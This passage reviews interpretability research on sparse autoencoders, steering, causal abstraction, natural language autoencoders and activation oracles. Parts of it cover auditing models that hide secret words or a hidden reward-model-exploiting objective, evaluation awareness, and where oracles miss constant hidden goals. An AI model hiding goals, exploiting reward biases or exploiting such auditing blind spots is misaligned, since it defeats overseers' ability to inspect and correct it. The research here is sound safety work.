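An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The win rate fell to 8.7 percent when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information across tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing against weak probes.

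Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more detail, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training), and then tested them on different prompts with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.

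The SAE had probably lost some of the information about harmful intent, rather than only splitting it across many latents. If it had only split the information, a probe on the full reconstruction, which combines all the latents, should have worked as well as one on the original activation, but it was significantly worse on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe, which suggests that much of the problem was the text used to train the SAEs.

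The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority after this and similar results from other groups, though they still consider SAEs useful for exploration. For example, SAE latents helped them notice that differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, revealed which dataset a prompt came from. Fixing this before the main comparison made the test fairer for the ordinary probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but then found that an ordinary probe could identify them too.

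Better reconstruction may not help much with such tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Similarly, Delisle and Tan found that removing the dominant direction reduced Qwen's reconstruction error by a third but changed the average accuracy of probes on four classification tasks by less than one percentage point.

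### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models from the public labels of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o mini write texts that did or did not contain each concept. For detection, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a language model judged whether the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three is poor. The table gives the averages for some of the methods:

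| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| **ReFT-r1** | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| **Difference in means** | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| **SAE latent with the matching label** | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| **SAE latent that best fits the examples** | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| **Linear probe** | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means takes the average activation when a concept is present and subtracts the average when it is absent. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering.

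The SAEs did poorly at detection mostly because their latents were badly labelled. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, almost as high as the other methods. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak performance. However, counting words scored 0.914 on the same test, so doing well did not require a deep understanding of the concepts.

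Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reliably indicates a concept may work poorly for making the model express it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the test was unfair to SAEs. They labelled latents using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A latent that was often active on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others got the label "baseball". They also favoured latents with a clear effect on the model's output, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, did in the original benchmark, but prompting was still better.

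Jørgensen and Hansen took their latents from the same public collection as AxBench, so good steering directions were already available there. However, they kept the topics that best matched a latent, whereas AxBench sampled widely from the existing labels. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but someone with a particular topic in mind may not find a suitable one.

Delisle and Tan also found that the choice of latents matters. They tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 most important latents. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32 percent of the time with the same SAE when they left out latents that helped rebuild the dominant direction.

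### Is the dictionary or the format at fault?

A linear probe also describes a concept with a single direction. When a probe beats an SAE, the problem is in the SAE's dictionary, because a useful direction exists and the SAE has either missed it or spread it over several latents. The detection results mostly fit this explanation, and so does ReFT-r1's large lead over SAEs at steering.

An SAE assumes more than a probe. It needs a short list of directions, learned without knowing the task, to work for every text, while a probe can combine hundreds of weak signals for a single purpose. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be one concept inside the model, and that their probe may have found a useful mixture. In that case, the lack of an SAE latent for harmful intent could be correct. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly note that even a perfect list of the model's features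 might have given probes only a small advantage.

Prompting steers models better than ReFT-r1 does, which is the result that could most plausibly count against directions in general. A prompt can affect the whole computation, while ReFT-r1 adds one vector at one layer. But Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage unrelated to how the models represent concepts.

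These benchmarks also favour methods that learn from examples, because the researchers chose the concepts in advance. A probe cannot be used to find a concept that nobody thought to test, and finding such concepts is the main reason to train an SAE.

The tests would also miss most of the structure that single directions leave out. The classification tasks need only a yes or no answer, which linear probes can get right even when a feature is circular, as with the days of the week.

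## Would a more expressive format find more?

A researcher who suspects that descriptions based on single directions miss structure can switch to a richer format, such as PolySAE, which adds products of latents, or semantic regexes, which allow alternatives and sequences. The most expressive formats, with almost no limits, include a neural network that can rearrange activations in any way and free text written by a language model. Both can describe circles, interactions and computations, but they can also produce convincing descriptions of structure that is not in the network. Genomics researchers had a mild version of this problem when the extra parameters in dinucleotide models seemed to be fitting noise.

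### Matching a network to an algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme version using causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm's steps and intermediate values, then looks for a part of the network's activation that plays the role of each value.

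One of their tasks compares two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The real items were lists of numbers, but to use colours as a simpler example, the answer for (red, red, blue, green) is "no" because the left pair matches and the right pair does not.

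To test the algorithm, the researcher also runs the network on a second input whose left pair does not match. The researcher then replaces the part of the first run's activation that supposedly represents "the left pair matches" with the same part from the second run. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes". The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task.

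A network rarely keeps such a value in a few neurons of its own. The researcher therefore uses an alignment map, φ, which converts an activation into another list of the same length. The swap takes place in the new list, and the reverse map then converts the result back:

new activation = φ⁻¹( φ(first), with some entries replaced by those of φ(second) ).

Training adjusts φ until the swaps succeed as often as possible, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. If accuracy is high, researchers usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

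### Why an unrestricted map can always produce a match

Sutter and colleagues proved that this conclusion fails if φ can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, a perfect match exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
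- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof makes the map behave like a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, φ can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and store it in one entry, then record the input in the other entries. After a swap, the list might combine "the left pair does not match" with the record of an input whose left pair does match. No real input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network output "yes". The map has then carried out the algorithm, and the network has only turned the activation it is given into an answer.

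Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On a small network with random weights, nonlinear maps reached more than 80 percent accuracy. The researchers also tested Pythia language models on a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana". On this task, nonlinear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these results, because a random network does not solve the task.

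### What linear maps prevent and what they cost

A linear map cannot work as a lookup table because it applies the same operation to every activation. Researchers usually restrict φ further, to rotations. Swapping one entry after a rotation has a simple effect:

new activation = first + (w · second − w · first) w

where w is a direction of length one. The same w has to work for every pair of inputs, and the swap can change the activation only along w. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, including before training began.

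With this restriction, the researcher has to assume the linear representation hypothesis before looking. A linear map could miss a value stored in the onion-like form that Csordás and colleagues found. In the third layer of the small network, linear maps became much less accurate, while nonlinear ones remained nearly perfect. The layer might have kept the information in a nonlinear form, or the nonlinear maps might have computed the missing values themselves. The nonlinear maps would be accurate in both cases, so their accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. Without an assumption about how networks represent information, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

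Even linear maps can create false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained maps on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, yet replacing "man" with "woman" in a swap made plural verbs more likely. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, but this was enough to let a swap read along one direction, a, and write along another, u:

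new activation = first + (a · second − a · first) u, with a · u = 1.

Suppose the first number in an activation is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the second controls whether the verb is singular or plural. With a = (1, 0.1) and u = (0, 10), replacing "man" with "woman" adds (0, 20) to the activation. This pushes the verb strongly towards the plural, although the model itself doesn't connect the two numbers.

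A false match is harder to recognize when the feature is plausible. On two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the more flexible maps found a feature for carrying the one that rotations could not find. Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but this is good evidence that Llama did not rely on the supposed carry feature.

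### Describing activations in free text

Free text can express anything that can be described, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe an activation only as a combination of latents from a fixed list (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*).

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used text in place of a list of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the error

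‖ x − R(V(x)) ‖².

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then used reinforcement learning to reduce the error, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style. Reconstructions from the summaries alone explained about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. After the full training, the figure was 60 to 80 percent for three Claude models.

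The two parts might develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions led to several findings that the researchers then checked in other ways. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line, before the model had written anything, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to a mouse and words that fit it, then reconstructed an activation from each version. Steering with the difference between the two activations made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half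 the time.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. In a third case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of 491, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

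### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can be false even when the activation is successfully reconstructed from it. The reconstructor needs enough information to identify the activation, and a false statement can supply that information. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention, but the false claim still pointed to Korean history.

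Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests support this argument. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. These were averages, and the pattern was too noisy to identify false claims in a single description. As reconstruction improved during training, the share of false claims stayed about the same. In some early runs without the initial summaries, reconstruction improved even as the text became garbled.

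*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar evidence from an early version of the method by Chalnev. Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation while leaving out properties that a simple probe can detect.

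Researchers can check claims about the input by reading the input, but they have no such record of what a model believes or intends. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably not a true account of the computation, but nobody can rule it out, so the study calls such descriptions "implausible" rather than false.

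Šekrst and Geld also offer weaker readings of the case studies. In one, the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They think this changed the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like an extra instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that this part of the activation affects whether the model gives an odd or even number, but "belief" is only one possible interpretation of it.

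The same problem affects claims that a model knows it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of Opus 4.6's transcripts had at least one description that mentioned a test. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something about tests, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, a feature for artificial-looking prompts would give the same results.

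### Better reconstruction, worse answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on questions with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave the model either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question.

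The verbalizer never had the text, so the activations must have contained the relevant information. But the verbalizer may have done some of the reasoning. If an activation represents steamships and telegrams, a verbalizer could reasonably infer "nineteenth century" even if the original model did not.

In another test, a misleading mark pointed to the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the model's mistake, then asked a judge to tell from an NLA description whether it had. Scores on this test and on bloggers' ages stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better NLA designs did not help. The activations may contain little of this information.

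After step 100, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind the answer to a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because a description has limited space, and details that help reconstruction leave less room for details that help a reader. An auditor who chose the NLA with the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a worse tool. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

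### Writing examples instead of descriptions

Another use of free text doesn't need a reconstructor. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model and measuring how closely its activations align with that direction.

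They tested the method on steering vectors for 334 known concepts. A judge read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten options:

| Source of the texts | Concepts identified (%) |
|---|---|
| **Written examples** | 95.8 |
| **NLA descriptions** | 92.8 |
| **Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text** | 61.4 |
| **Untrained version of the writing model** | 19.5 |
| **Written examples for a different vector** | 0.0 |

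The last two rows make the first two more convincing. The untrained model scored only somewhat above the 10 percent expected from guessing, and examples for the wrong vector did not lead the judge to the right concept.

An example is easy to verify but leaves the interpretation to the reader, much as token highlights do. A language model did worse at labeling SAE latents with these examples than with excerpts from ordinary text. The model that wrote the examples also failed to activate 6.5 percent of the latents.

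### Activation oracles and their blind spots

A researcher can ask about something directly instead of waiting for a description to mention it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a hidden system prompt. In others, it had to answer yes/no questions about a text or give the words just before or after the activations.

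They then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. This was a demanding test because the oracles had never trained on activations from such models.

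In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles did worse after training on the model they had to examine. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word, and 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same one.

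Probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracle, but the oracle's answers did not include it. This may be because a concept present in every training example does not help distinguish one answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

This is a serious problem for auditing, because a hidden goal might also be present all the time. An SAE can lack a latent for such a goal, but a researcher can at least measure what it failed to reconstruct. When an oracle leaves something out of a fluent answer, nothing in the answer reveals the gap. Oracles can also make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their own oracles did so confidently, and that rewording a question could change scores by 10 percentage points.

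### Five checks for a richer format

A richer format should first work on held-out data, and that data has to differ from the training data in the right way. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps were nearly perfect on new sentences containing familiar names, which alone would have suggested a general mechanism. But accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from training, which showed that the maps depended on particular names.

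The format should also do worse on an untrained network. One simple measure is

credit = score on the trained network − score on the same network with random weights.

For the eight-layer map on the largest Pythia model, both scores were close to 100 percent, so it earns almost no credit.

Researchers can use planted structure to test whether a format misses something real or describes something that isn't there. Models with secret words are useful for finding omissions. Finding false descriptions requires networks or data known to lack something, such as Chanin and colleagues' artificial features, which occur together but do not interact.

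Interventions should test whether changing a supposed feature changes the output as predicted, and whether removing it harms the behaviour it is meant to explain. The carry feature in Llama passed the first test but failed the second.

Finally, a more expressive format should improve the description enough to justify its added complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule in statistics, applies a penalty of about ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter when there are n observations. With 1,000 binding sites, this is about 5 bits. The dinucleotide model for a ten-letter motif has 81 more parameters than the position weight matrix, so it would have to save about 400 bits in describing the sites, or 0.4 bits per site. Counting parameters is less useful when the format includes a whole language model. It is more practical then to compare the format with the simplest method that has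 access to the same information. Probing researchers have proposed several other ways to balance accuracy against complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question.

### Applying the checks to natural language autoencoders

The best held-out test of NLAs used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and taught it to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on ordinary text that excluded these documents, then gave them to AI agents investigating the model. With the NLA, agents could discover that the model was exploiting known biases, even without access to its training data. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate,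 but not that they were all ways of exploiting those biases.

This is a clear case of a richer format finding more. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model being studied, so it had also learned about the invented documents, and some of the explanation could have come from that knowledge. An NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the descriptions depended at least partly on the activations.

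For an untrained-network baseline, researchers would have to start the verbalizer and reconstructor from a trained model, because a random model cannot write descriptions, and then give them activations from a random one. Sutter and colleagues showed that a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs. A good verbalizer might therefore learn to name the topic of a text even from a random network. If so, naming the topic would not be evidence of what a network learned in training, and only claims about plans, conclusions or beliefs would be evidence for the format.

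NLAs are fairly good at finding planted secrets. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to hide a word, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions named the secret for most of the fine-tuned models. They also tried arithmetic with words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the best position, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions named the expected fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. NLAs are much less reliable in their specific claims about a text, many of which are false, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

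The interventions gave mixed results. Steering with the edited poem worked about half the time, but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may explain the difference.

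An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An alternative that takes less compute is to have a language model read the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would probably score well on all their basic tests. Descriptions helped Qwen3-8B with the questions about authors and books, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs are easiest to justify when the transcript does not contain the answer, as with the secret words and the hidden objective.
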